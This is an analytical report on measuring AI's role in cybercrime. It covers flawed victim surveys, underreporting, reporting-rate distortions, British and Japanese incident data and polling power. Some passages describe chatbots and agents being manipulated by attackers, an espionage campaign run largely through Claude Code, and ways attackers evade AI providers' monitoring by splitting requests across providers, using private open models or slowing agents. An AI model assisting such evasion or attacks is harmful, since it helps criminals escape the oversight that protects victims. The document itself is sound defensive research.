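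Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the findings almost complete nonsense and that another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked the methods. MIT Sloan then removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

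A year later, on October 14, 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported a similar number from the *Ransomware Risk Report*, a survey by Semperis, which sells identity security and recovery products. THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) breaks the figure down into 40 percent of respondents who reported an AI-based attack and 44 percent who reported that attackers had manipulated the victim's own AI agents or systems. More than half of the 84 percent therefore concerns AI as a target. Tricking a company's chatbot into revealing a password is a real and fairly new kind of attack, but a person can do it without using AI of their own.

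The 84 percent is also a share of victims, although the CBS headline and Semperis' own web page both present it as a share of attacks. The survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals, all from organizations that ransomware had disrupted, and 69 percent had been targeted more than once in a year. Suppose 100 victims suffer three attacks each, and 84 report AI in one attack. AI would then have played a part in attacks on 84 percent of victims, but in only 28 percent of all attacks.

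Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI was involved, and few victims see a provider's logs or an attacker's server. *Ransomware gangs threaten Australian executives & families* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AI featured in every attack in the Australian findings, which suggests that respondents defined AI involvement very broadly. Semperis' figures also can't show a trend, because the company changed its sampling from earlier years.

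Other surveys give different numbers. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that over a quarter of organizations worldwide, and 22 percent in the UK, experienced AI-generated attacks. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) finds that 65 percent of ransomware victims "confirmed" that AI made the attack more effective, but this is a claim about uplift, which victims cannot confirm.

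### Will the evidence get worse?

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that defenders may lose much of their view of attackers' AI use over the next few years, because the best evidence depends on attackers using models hosted by a provider. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately leaves no logs with any provider. According to the essay, attackers will probably move away from hosted models if any one of three things happens: open models become about as cost-effective, providers' safeguards become too restrictive, or most attacks turn out not to need the strongest models.

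Attackers who keep using hosted models can still split the work among several providers. One provider might see a request to summarize a company's staff list and another a request to fix a login script, and neither would have reason to suspect an attack. Attackers can also disguise the traces they leave on a victim's machines, for example by slowing an agent down to human speed, and models may get better at hiding the traces they leave.

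Stronger safeguards can make attackers' use of AI harder to measure. Anthropic now blocks some prohibited requests on its most capable models as they arrive. If that drives attackers to open models, Anthropic will find fewer malicious accounts, and an analyst could mistake the drop for a decline in AI use.

Better forensics could make up for part of the loss. Many attackers rely on public tools that connect a model to hacking software. Miessler tracks 154 such open-source tools and records which ones attackers have used. Defenders can run these tools on a practice network, record the patterns they produce and look for those patterns in real intrusions. They would still have to rule out security testers and account for attackers who have altered the tools. Running a model privately also keeps the evidence in one place, so police who seize the server may find the model, prompts and results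 together.

However, forensics on a victim's network can recover only what happened there. Two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude to develop malware, and that work takes place before the victim has anything to record. An investigator may eventually learn to recognize an agent moving through a network, but will rarely be able to tell whether a model helped plan the attack or write the code. If attackers do move to private models, defenders will probably keep some visibility into autonomous attacks but lose most of it for AI-assisted preparation.

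The essay notes that attackers may keep using hosted models, rather than switch to running their own, as long as hosted models are clearly better for some tasks. It proposes a public exchange where model providers, cloud companies and others would combine what they see. This could help detect attackers who split their work between providers, but not those who run everything themselves. Providers share findings only when it suits them, so a government would probably need to set up the exchange and require participation.

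### Why AI use is not uplift

Even complete records of AI use would not show what difference AI made, because attackers can use AI for work they would have done anyway. If a ransomware gang has only enough negotiators to handle 50 victims a year, using AI to write malware faster saves wages but adds no victims. A survey that counted all 50 attacks as AI-enabled would still be correct.

A single attack in the same survey by a beginner who could not have attacked anyone without AI would be entirely due to uplift. Both cases get the same label, "AI-enabled". So if AI played a part in 400 of 1,000 attacks, the number that would not have happened without it could be anywhere from zero to 400. That range doesn't account for any attacks that became more damaging or that attackers launched with the time AI saved them.

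The most serious case in Anthropic's data has the same ambiguity. A state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and had it carry out much of an espionage campaign with little human input. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100. The logs clearly show that AI did much of the work. But a state can also hire more hackers, and the logs can't show whether this one would have done so and reached the same targets without AI.

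## How much cybercrime goes unreported, and how does that distort trends?

Investigators can look for AI only in the attacks they hear about, and they don't hear about most of them. Criminologists call the crime missing from official records the "dark figure". Surveys in the US and Britain suggest that police learn of only about one in ten frauds against individuals. Continual changes in the share of crime that victims report are a bigger obstacle to detecting AI uplift than a large dark figure, which would not by itself prevent detection. For hacking in England and Wales, that share seems to have doubled within a year.

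An incident can drop out of the record at four points:

- The victim never notices it. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 69 percent of large businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, but only 42 percent of the smallest had. Attackers may prefer large firms, but small firms may also be worse at spotting attacks.
- The victim notices it but doesn't report it.
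- The authorities receive a report but don't count it as a crime. Until December 2025, police in England and Wales treated fraud reports from two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, only as information, according to the UK's Office for National Statistics.
- The authorities count it but don't publish it. The Office for National Statistics left recorded fraud and cybercrime out of one of its crime bulletins while the police moved to a new reporting system.

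### Why victims stay silent

Survey evidence suggests that victims fail to report cybercrime more out of indifference than out of shame, the usual explanation. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks people about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. In the Office for National Statistics' results for the year to March 2025, victims mentioned shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13 percent of fraud incidents and 5 percent of hacking incidents. In 40 percent of fraud incidents, they said the fraud had not affected them at all. Of the victims who lost money, 70 percent lost less than £250, and 70 percent got all of it back. Victims whose banks have already refunded a small loss have little reason to report it to the police.

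These answers describe how the crime affected people, not why they kept quiet, so the inference is indirect. The survey probably also understates shame. Lohr points out in *Fighting Fraud with Statistics* that fraud surveys can miss victims who are unwilling to report what happened or don't know they were defrauded.

### Where the 15 percent comes from

The most quoted estimate is that only 15 percent of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, for example, attributes this finding to the US Justice Department. The figure very probably comes from a telephone survey about ordinary fraud, conducted in November 1991, when few Americans had ever been online.

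*Victimization of Persons by Fraud* (Titus, Heinzelmann and Boyle, 1995) describes that survey, in which the department's research arm and a polling firm asked 1,246 adults about frauds such as fake prizes, bogus car repairs and worthless warranties. The respondents described 711 incidents from the previous year, most of them failed attempts. They had reported 15 percent of the incidents to some authority, and 62 percent of those reports went to law enforcement, so police heard about roughly 9 percent of the incidents. People who reported got little out of it, which may be another reason others don't report.

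The department's summary, the National Institute of Justice's *Fraud Victimization* (1995), gives both percentages correctly. Later versions dropped the second one. Romance Scams Now's *Financial Fraud Crime Victims* puts the share of "the nation's fraud victims" who report to law enforcement at 15 percent, which could easily be misquoted as the share of cybercrime that is reported.

Newer figures come from a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, PYMNTS's *Scam Victims Stay Silent but Banks Pay the Price*, and *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*, a local news summary of official British data. The law firm Alston & Bird gives a figure for businesses from the 2025/2026 breaches survey.

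| Who | Reported to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 1991, fraud incidents including failed attempts | Any authority | 15% |
| The same incidents | Law enforcement | about 9% |
| US fraud victims, 2017 | Police | 14% |
| England and Wales, fraud offences, figure published with the 2025 data | Police or Action Fraud | about 12% (one in eight) |
| US fraud victims who lost less than $1,000 | Federal Trade Commission | 2% |
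| US fraud victims who lost more than $1,000 | Federal Trade Commission | 6.7% |
| UK businesses, 2025/2026, most disruptive breach | Anyone outside the business | 40% |

So 15 percent is a reasonable guess for fraud against individuals, even though the citation is wrong, but it doesn't apply to ransomware or intrusions into companies. Victims also report fraud to banks more often than to the police. In the 2017 survey, 31 percent told their bank or card company.

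### How a changing rate creates a false trend

Reports can cover a small fraction of crime and still show the right trend if the reporting rate stays the same. If victims always report 15 percent of crimes, a 10 percent rise in crime produces a 10 percent rise in reports. But if the reporting rate goes from 15 to 20 percent while crime stays level, reports rise by a third.

Changes in the reporting rate distort trends more when the rate is low. If the rate started at 80 percent, a rise of five percentage points would add only about 6 percent to the number of reports.

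For England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics publishes survey estimates alongside the number of reports to Action Fraud, the national reporting service until December 2025. "Computer misuse" here means hacking and viruses. The last column divides reports by the survey estimate to give a rough reporting rate.

| Year to March 2025 | Survey estimate | Change | Reports to Action Fraud | Change | Reports ÷ estimate, previous year → this year |
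|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4.2 million | +31% | 299,046 | -4% | 10% → 7% |
| Computer misuse | 692,000 | -32% | 55,576 | +36% | 4% → 8% |

The survey showed hacking falling and fraud rising, whereas the reports alone suggested that hacking was rising sharply and fraud was easing.

The last column only approximates a reporting rate. Action Fraud also took reports from businesses, which the household survey leaves out. The survey also covers an earlier period. People interviewed from April 2024 described crimes from as early as April 2023, so its estimates are centered about six months before the reports, and a late surge in hacking would show up in the reports first. Still, the Office for National Statistics advises against using the recorded figures for trends in either type of crime.

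A shift in the type of victim can distort trends in the same way, even if no individual becomes more or less likely to report. At the two Federal Trade Commission rates in the first table, if fraudsters switched from 100,000 victims who each lose more than $1,000 to 200,000 who each lose less, reports would fall from 6,700 to 4,000 while the number of victims doubled. AI could plausibly cause such a shift because it makes small frauds cheaper to run.

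### What is changing the rate now

The largest change to US reporting requirements will come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require covered organizations to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

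PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026) puts the number of organizations covered by the proposed rule at 316,244, though many commenters asked for a narrower scope. Even if the scope is narrowed, CISA's totals will probably jump when mandatory reporting begins, which will be poor evidence of a change in attacker activity. CISA also introduced a more detailed reporting form on November 9, which may shift the mix of incident types reported.

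In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires important organizations to send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but many were late, so its effect on reporting will appear at different times in different countries. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products from September 11, 2026, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. If counts of exploited vulnerabilities rise in late 2026, it will be hard to tell whether the reporting requirement or the new model caused the increase. The requirement's effect on public counts may be smaller because the reports go to authorities and not straight into a public catalogue.

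The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in Parliament in November 2025, contains the same two deadlines as NIS2. Anyone reading the statistics needs the date the duties come into force, which can be well after a law passes.

A change in British counting rules may matter more in the short run. On December 4, 2025, Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud, and police now class reports from Cifas as crimes if they meet the official counting rules. Cifas supplied 381,709 reports in the year to March 2025. If all of them had qualified, the number of frauds classed as crimes that year would have been about 681,000 instead of 299,000, with no increase in actual fraud. Cifas also now shares reports it used to hold back.

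Insurance also affects how many incidents are reported. According to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), the share of small UK businesses with cyber insurance rose from 49 to 62 percent in a year. Policies generally require holders to notify the insurer promptly of an incident. If insured firms kept claiming at the same rate, claims from small businesses would grow by 27 percent with no increase in attacks. Some insurers may also want a police report before they pay, which would raise the police figures.

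Public attention to AI may also affect reporting, because people who expect more attacks probably look harder for them and report more of what they find. In interviews for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, most organizations knew of no AI use in attacks on them but assumed that attackers used it. Interviewees also thought phishing had become easier to commit and more frequent. Yet the share of businesses reporting any phishing was 38 percent, no higher than the year before and down from 42 percent two years earlier, although a given business may receive more phishing messages than it used to.

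### Loss surveys can err upward

Surveys get around the reporting problem, but they have a different one when they try to measure money. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, show that one or two answers can supply most of a national estimate. In a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. If one of them claims to have lost $50,000, the estimate rises by

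*$50,000 × 200,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion*

If next year's sample happens not to include such a person, cybercrime will appear to have fallen by $10 billion.

In the 1991 telephone survey, for example, Titus and colleagues multiplied an average loss of $216 by the number of American adults and got $40 billion a year. The two largest losses they listed were $65,000 and $50,000. Leaving aside the survey's small weighting adjustments, those two incidents make up about 43 percent of the money lost in the sample, or $17 billion of the $40 billion. Titus and colleagues believed that people with very high losses were not overrepresented, but a sample of 1,246 is too small to confirm that when two cases make up so much of the total.

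Mistakes and lies in survey answers don't cancel out, because a reported loss can't be less than zero. Somebody who lost $500 can understate it by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. Florêncio and Herley cite a 2006 identity theft survey in which the Federal Trade Commission discarded two of about 5,000 answers as unreliable. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. The commission's published estimates were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008, which looks much more like noise than like real changes in losses.

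These survey errors are worse for rare crimes. If 1 percent of people have been victims and another 1 percent falsely say they have, up to half of the victims counted in the survey may not be real. And if victims are five times as likely as others to respond, the survey's estimate will be about five times the true rate.

Florêncio and Herley suggest using the ratio of mean to median loss as a warning sign. The ratio is about four for US household wealth, which is highly concentrated, and they consider anything with a higher ratio too concentrated to estimate reliably from a sample of feasible size. In one set of complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the ratio was nearly ten ($5,580 to $575).

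British business losses are a very poor measure by that standard. In the 2025/2026 breaches survey, the median cost of a firm's most disruptive breach was zero, while the top 5 percent of cases cost £4,000 or more. About 1,000 businesses in the sample had identified a breach, so a national total would depend heavily on some 50 of them. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* acknowledges that the costs are the firms' own perceptions, not audited figures.

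Florêncio and Herley conclude that cybercrime surveys can't be trusted. That seems right for estimates of money lost, but too harsh for counts of victims. A respondent who invents a loss adds only one false victim to the sample, however large the loss, and if the share of such respondents stays about the same from year to year, the trend in victim counts can still be informative.

### Measuring without relying on reports

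The best remedy is to ask a large random sample the same questions every year, as the Crime Survey does. Changes in police recording or in victims' willingness to report crimes don't affect its results. But the survey leaves out businesses, and the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* lists coverage of businesses as a main strength of the police data.

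The breaches survey covers businesses, but because its wording changed, its overall figure is comparable only from the 2023/2024 survey onward. ChatGPT was already out by then, so there is no baseline from before attackers had chatbots. Serious attacks are also too rare for a sample this size to track reliably. The share of businesses that reported ransomware fell from 3 percent to 1 percent in the latest survey, and 1 percent of 2,112 businesses is about 21.

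Sensors such as decoy systems don't rely on victims to report attacks. An operator who runs the same decoys for years can measure attempts per decoy, and reporting laws won't affect the result. However, decoys mostly attract attackers who scan the whole internet. They miss phone fraud and attacks aimed at a particular company, and they can't measure what real victims lose.

A third method, capture-recapture, estimates the dark figure from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the first list has *n1* entries, the second has *n2*, and *m* entries are on both, the estimated total is

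*N = n1 × n2 ÷ m*

Suppose the police know of 200 ransomware victims in some region, insurers know of 150, and 30 are on both lists. The police list contains 30 of the insurers' 150 victims, or 20 percent. If it also contains 20 percent of all victims, there are 1,000 victims in total. The two lists together contain 320 of them, so the dark figure, the number of victims on neither list, is 680.

The calculation requires that being on one list doesn't make a victim more or less likely to be on the other. It also requires matching victims correctly across the lists, which is difficult when they are anonymous. If the analyst recognizes only 15 of the 30 victims who appear on both lists, the estimate doubles to 2,000.

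Lists built from press reports fall far short of the independence requirement, because they tend to include the same famous cases and miss the same obscure ones. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, 100 of them famous, and two press-based lists. Each list has a 90 percent chance of including any given famous attack and a 5 percent chance of including any other. Each will then have about 135 entries, with about 83 appearing on both. The formula gives an estimate of 219 attacks, less than a quarter of the true number. Public ledgers of AI-assisted attacks draw on published reports, so two of them would overlap in the same way.

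Victims on one list can also be less likely to appear on the other, which makes the estimate too high. Ransomware gangs publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so a list from the gangs' websites and a list of ransom payments would have few names in common even if both were complete.

Press attention varies over time, so the bias does too, and this can distort the trend as well as the count. If journalists become more interested in AI attacks and each list's chance of including an obscure case rises from 5 to 10 percent, the lists grow to 180 entries each, with 90 in common. The estimate then rises 64 percent, from 219 to 360, although the true number of attacks is still 1,000.

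## Have attacks and losses risen overall?

Attacks on organizations have probably risen since September 2026. Britain's cybersecurity agency reports more AI-assisted attacks, and Japanese companies reported data breaches in early October at about five times September's daily rate. There is no good evidence yet of a similar rise among households, and two polls found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who experienced cyber incidents between June and September. It is harder to say whether losses have risen, because little of this evidence concerns money.

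### Britain's "marked rise"

On November 24, 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organizations in several sectors had told the agency about attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, written for authorized security testing, let a model carry out the steps of an intrusion by itself. According to the NCSC, Artex is drawing the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

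The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploit are new, and that the tools inside these frameworks offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. It still describes "an uplift in capability", which comes from greater speed and lower cost. The agency says the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and run cheaply at scale, partly because attackers can pair them with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Attackers who can search many more targets for little money will break into more of them, even if they use only known weaknesses.

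This is better evidence than a victim survey, since the NCSC helps to handle incidents and can recognize particular frameworks. But the agency gave no count or baseline. Its statement is also about attacks that involve AI, which can multiply without any rise in total attacks if existing attackers switch from manual work to AI.

The frameworks are also noisy, according to the NCSC, and therefore easy to detect. As a result, recorded intrusions can rise even when the actual number stays the same. Suppose defenders notice 30 percent of manual intrusions and 60 percent of those run by an agent. If attackers carry out 1,000 intrusions by hand, defenders notice 300. If attackers use agents for 200 of the 1,000, defenders notice 360, or 20 percent more. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier, which would reduce the number recorded.

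### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counts the reports it received from businesses about leaks of personal data through unauthorized access. The daily rates below are each total divided by the number of days it covers.

| 2026 | Reports | Per day | Over 100,000 people affected | Number affected unknown |
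|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 10 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 | 57 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 45 | 197 |

These figures are preliminary and grouped by the month the commission received the first report, not by the date of the break-in. They include suspected leaks but leave out government bodies and industries, such as finance and telecommunications, that report through other ministries.

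A greater willingness to report could explain some of the increase, but it would mostly add small incidents, which are the easiest to keep quiet. Reports of large leaks also rose, with businesses reporting 26 leaks affecting more than 100,000 people in the four months from April to July and 45 in the first 16 days of October. The PHP flaws can't have caused this rise, because the count ends a day before the earliest known attempts to exploit them.

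The number of attacks may still have grown much less than the number of reports. The commission notes that when a company gives its customers' data to a contractor and someone breaks into the contractor, both may report the same event. One attack on a contractor with many clients can therefore lead to many reports. At September's rate, the commission would have received about 162 reports in 16 days, but in October it received 668 more than that. Thirteen attacks on contractors with 50 reporting clients each would account for nearly all of the extra reports.

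Attacks of this kind did become more common in October. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a survey by MM Research Institute, a private firm, which found fewer than 10 breaches a month at providers of business cloud services until the summer. The number began to surge in October and reached 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. One of the November attacks, on a service called KARTE, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October.

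So the fivefold jump in reports overstates the rise in attacks, perhaps by a lot. But the survey also found evidence of a real change, since it counted 52 breaches at providers in one month, up from fewer than 10 a month before. The survey's total was 237 for all of November and the regulator's was 830 for half of October, which suggests that the two use very different units.

The increase also began before the autumn. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) cites 1,256 incidents for the previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month. If those incidents were counted under the same definition, the April 2026 count was almost 60 percent above that monthly average. Reports per day then nearly doubled between April and September.

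Xinhua's headline figure of 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once because several companies leaked their details. Six incidents affected more than 10 million people each, so a few very large breaches can dominate the total. The number of reports is a better guide to attackers' activity.

The table does not list the attackers' methods. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks in Japan as "powered by AI tools", and MM Research Institute also links the targeting of data hubs to the development of AI. The timing is consistent with this explanation, as is the NCSC's description of tools that search exhaustively for old weaknesses. But the same pattern would appear if a criminal group had worked out without AI that one cloud provider holds the data of hundreds of companies.

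Later Japanese counts will be harder to interpret. By the end of October, well-known companies were announcing possible leaks almost daily and the government had promised emergency measures. This has probably led other companies to check their own systems and find intrusions they would otherwise have missed.

### What the American polls could have detected

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. The title overstates this finding, because a poll with too small a sample can miss a real increase.

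For two polls of equal size, the smallest rise that they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

*rise = 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

*p* is the share of people affected at the start, and *n* is the number of respondents in each poll. The factor of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, and 0.84, which sets the 80 percent chance of detection.

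A reasonable assumption for *n* is about 2,000, because another survey by the same partners, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), had 2,015 respondents in October. A Gallup survey gives a rough guide to *p*. About 1 in 10 US adults said that in the past year a scammer had tricked them or someone in their household into losing money or giving access to a financial account (Thomson-DeVeaux, *Americans are inundated with suspected scams*, 2026).

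With 2,000 respondents and a starting share of 10 percent, the smallest rise the polls could reliably detect is about 2.7 percentage points. That is about 7 million more adults, or 27 percent more victims. The polls would have had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a one-point rise, to 11 percent.

The real threshold is probably higher, because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population. Epoch AI adjusts for this by calculating an effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If half of 2,000 respondents had a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the poll would be only as precise as a simple random sample of 1,600.

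The loss of precision can be larger than that. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.91 points for 4,682 respondents, the same as for a simple random sample of about 2,630. If the Epoch AI polls lost precision in the same proportion, the threshold would be about 3.5 points. They may well have lost less, since Consumer Reports used a different panel.

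The smallest increase that polls can detect also depends on how common the incident is. If half of all adults have experienced it, two polls of 2,000 people can detect an increase of about 9 percent in the number affected. If only 1 percent have experienced it, the number affected would have to roughly double for the polls to detect the increase. Polls of this size are therefore fairly good at tracking common nuisances but poor at tracking rare, serious crimes, such as a hacker emptying a bank account.

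The period the question covers matters just as much. If it asked about the past 12 months, the June and September polls would have about nine of those months in common. Suppose the share was 10 percent in June and the monthly rate of incidents then doubled. By September the 12-month share would have reached only about 12.5 percent, and the polls would miss a rise of that size about 30 percent of the time. If the question asked about the past month, the same doubling would raise the share from 10 to 20 percent of whatever group the question defined, and the polls would almost certainly detect it.

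June is also an imperfect baseline for measuring AI's effect, because other capable models had been public since the spring. The public had uninterrupted access to Claude Fable 5 only from July 1, so the September poll could reflect at most three months of that access. The polls are some evidence against a large change in household incidents over the summer, but they can't show whether AI had already raised the rate before June.

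### Why other surveys give such different numbers

In public surveys, the share of people who report being victims ranges from a tenth to three-quarters, mainly because the questions differ. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) separates attempts from losses. Pew Research Center (2025) asked about six types of online scam or attack, and Ipsos asked in its Consumer Tracker about any scam or identity theft. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes online safety, reports on five years of its surveys in *cybercrime victimization climbs to record high*.

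| Survey | What respondents reported | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Suspected scam attempts | Daily | 58% |
| Gallup, in Thomson-DeVeaux | Attempted scams | Daily | about 40% |
| Pew Research Center | An online scam or attack | Ever | about 75% under age 65, 66% from 65 |
| Ipsos | A scam or identity theft of some sort | Past year | 50% |
| National Cybersecurity Alliance | Cybercrime | 2025 survey | 44% |
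| AP-NORC | Losing money to a scam | Ever | 17% |
| Consumer Reports | Losing money to a scam, even if refunded | Ever | 17% |
| Gallup, in Thomson-DeVeaux | A scam that took money or account access from someone in the household | Past year | about 10% |

The two surveys that asked whether people had ever lost money got similar results, which makes their samples more credible. But such questions are nearly useless for detecting a recent change. If 17 percent of adults have lost money at some point and 1 percent lose money for the first time each year, doubling that yearly rate would add only one extra percentage point to the share after a year.

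More than half of adults see suspected scams every day, but fewer than one in five have ever lost money to one. If AI made a small number of scams far more convincing, it would add victims without changing how often most people report seeing scams.

Two of the surveys point to a rise. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's 44 percent was the highest in its five years of surveys, and Ipsos found an increase of 10 points over an earlier poll. The alliance's director, Lisa Plaggemier, says that AI lets criminals act more quickly and convincingly. The alliance's data suggest that broader changes also contributed. Dating scams rose from 22 percent of incidents in 2022 to 29 percent in 2025, but over the same years the share of respondents who experienced cyberbullying rose from 13 to 23 percent. AI can help bullies too, for example by faking pictures, but other likely causes of such fast growth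 in bullying alongside fraud include more time spent online and a greater readiness to call an unpleasant experience an incident.

### Breaches, ransomware and money

Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 percent of breaches in the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach study, as cited in CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). Exploitation was the most common way in, and CrowdStrike describes its share as growing. Mandiant's figure for its own 2025 investigations was almost the same, at 32 percent.

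Exploitation's share of breaches can't show whether breaches became more numerous, but it helps in judging how much a change in that one method would matter. Suppose AI had raised the number of breaches through exploitation by half and changed nothing else. Every 100 breaches would have become 115.5, an increase of less than a sixth, and exploitation's share would have risen from 31 to 40 percent. The total would have grown only this much even though attackers had become much more productive at the task AI developers test most. CrowdStrike makes a related point about defense, noting that 69 percent of breaches begin in other ways, such as with stolen passwords, phishing or access through a trusted partner.

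Security companies' findings support the NCSC's view that the methods are familiar. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) collects reports from around the Black Hat security conference in August. In one, identity or privilege problems, such as misused accounts, played a part in 75 percent of completed investigations. This doesn't contradict Verizon's 31 percent, because an intruder can enter through a software flaw and then use a stolen password to go further. In another, attackers needed under 30 minutes to spread from the first machine.

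By contrast, the British government's breaches survey found that the share of businesses affected by ransomware fell from 3 to 1 percent. Both the survey and Verizon's report came out before the autumn, so neither can confirm or contradict the NCSC.

The evidence on financial losses is the weakest. AP-NORC refers to a surge in American losses from online scams, but its poll counted people rather than the money they lost. In the Gallup survey, nearly half of those affected reported losing more than $500, so the median loss was about $500 or less. The survey figure doesn't show how large the losses above $500 were, and a few very large ones could make up most of the total. The Japanese regulator counts people whose data leaked, most of whom may never lose anything. The company bears the first costs of such a breach, since it has to investigate, notify its customers and perhaps close a service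 for weeks. Criminals may use the stolen data for fraud months later, possibly in another country, and nobody may connect the fraud to the breach.

### Can all of these findings be true?

| Evidence | Population | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, in Martin | Organizations in several sectors | Since September 2026 | Attacks assisted by AI | "Marked rise", no figure |
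| Personal Information Protection Commission | Japanese businesses, with some industries left out | April to October 16, 2026 | Reports of actual or suspected leaks | Five times as many per day in October as in September |
| Edelman | US adults | June and September 2026 | People who experienced a cyber incident | No detectable increase |
| Verizon, in CrowdStrike | Organizations with data breaches | 2026 edition | Breaches that began with exploitation | 31% |

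The American polls are mostly compatible with the Japanese and NCSC figures. The steepest part of the Japanese increase came in October, after the second American poll. The NCSC's period runs from September to late November, so it barely overlaps with the polls. Even if the dates matched, people often don't notice an attack on a company that holds their data, so they would tell a pollster in good faith that nothing had happened. A tenfold increase in attacks on cloud providers might not change any household's answers for months.

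The size of the Japanese jump remains difficult to explain. Attackers can use the same frameworks against targets in any country, so if AI were the main cause, similar jumps should appear wherever companies must report breaches. The NCSC describes a rise in Britain but reports nothing comparable to a fivefold increase. Japan may have had an unusually large number of exposed cloud services, or the language barrier may have protected its companies until models became fluent in Japanese. Duplicate reports could also explain most of the difference. A count of separate attacks, with all the reports about one contractor merged, would show how much is left to explain.

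The starting dates don't quite match either. The NCSC dates its rise from September, whereas Japanese reports had been increasing since at least June. Gradual adoption of AI could produce a slow increase followed by a jump once a convenient framework became popular. The same pattern could appear if ordinary crime was already rising steadily for other reasons and AI added to it only in the autumn.

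It is also unclear what happened to households before the summer. The National Cybersecurity Alliance found a record share of victims in 2025, but British businesses were no more likely to report phishing in the latest breaches survey than the year before. Both may be right, because the surveys cover different people and count different things. An American poll that repeated the June questions this winter would be more informative than either, because it would cover the months in which the NCSC and the Japanese regulator recorded their increases.

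## What do underground prices and forum discussions reveal?

Attackers buy much of what they use from other criminals, so AI's effects could appear in underground markets before they appear in victim counts. In one widely quoted series, the average price of access to a company's network fell by 69 percent between early 2023 and early 2026. Other prices rose over part of that period, and none of the series isolates the effect of AI. Users of criminal forums were still experimenting with AI in 2025. By mid-2026 they had widely adopted Claude for routine coding, but few seemed to be earning more from it.

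### What is for sale

Stolen logins are among the cheapest goods sold underground. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) found a median asking price of $5 for the data from one device on Genesis Market, which sold data taken from infected computers, and $7 for single online accounts sold elsewhere.

Access to a whole company costs more. Initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access to others, often ransomware gangs. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) finds that brokers mostly offer logins to remote desktops and virtual private networks, and that about a third of these logins give control over the company's whole Windows network.

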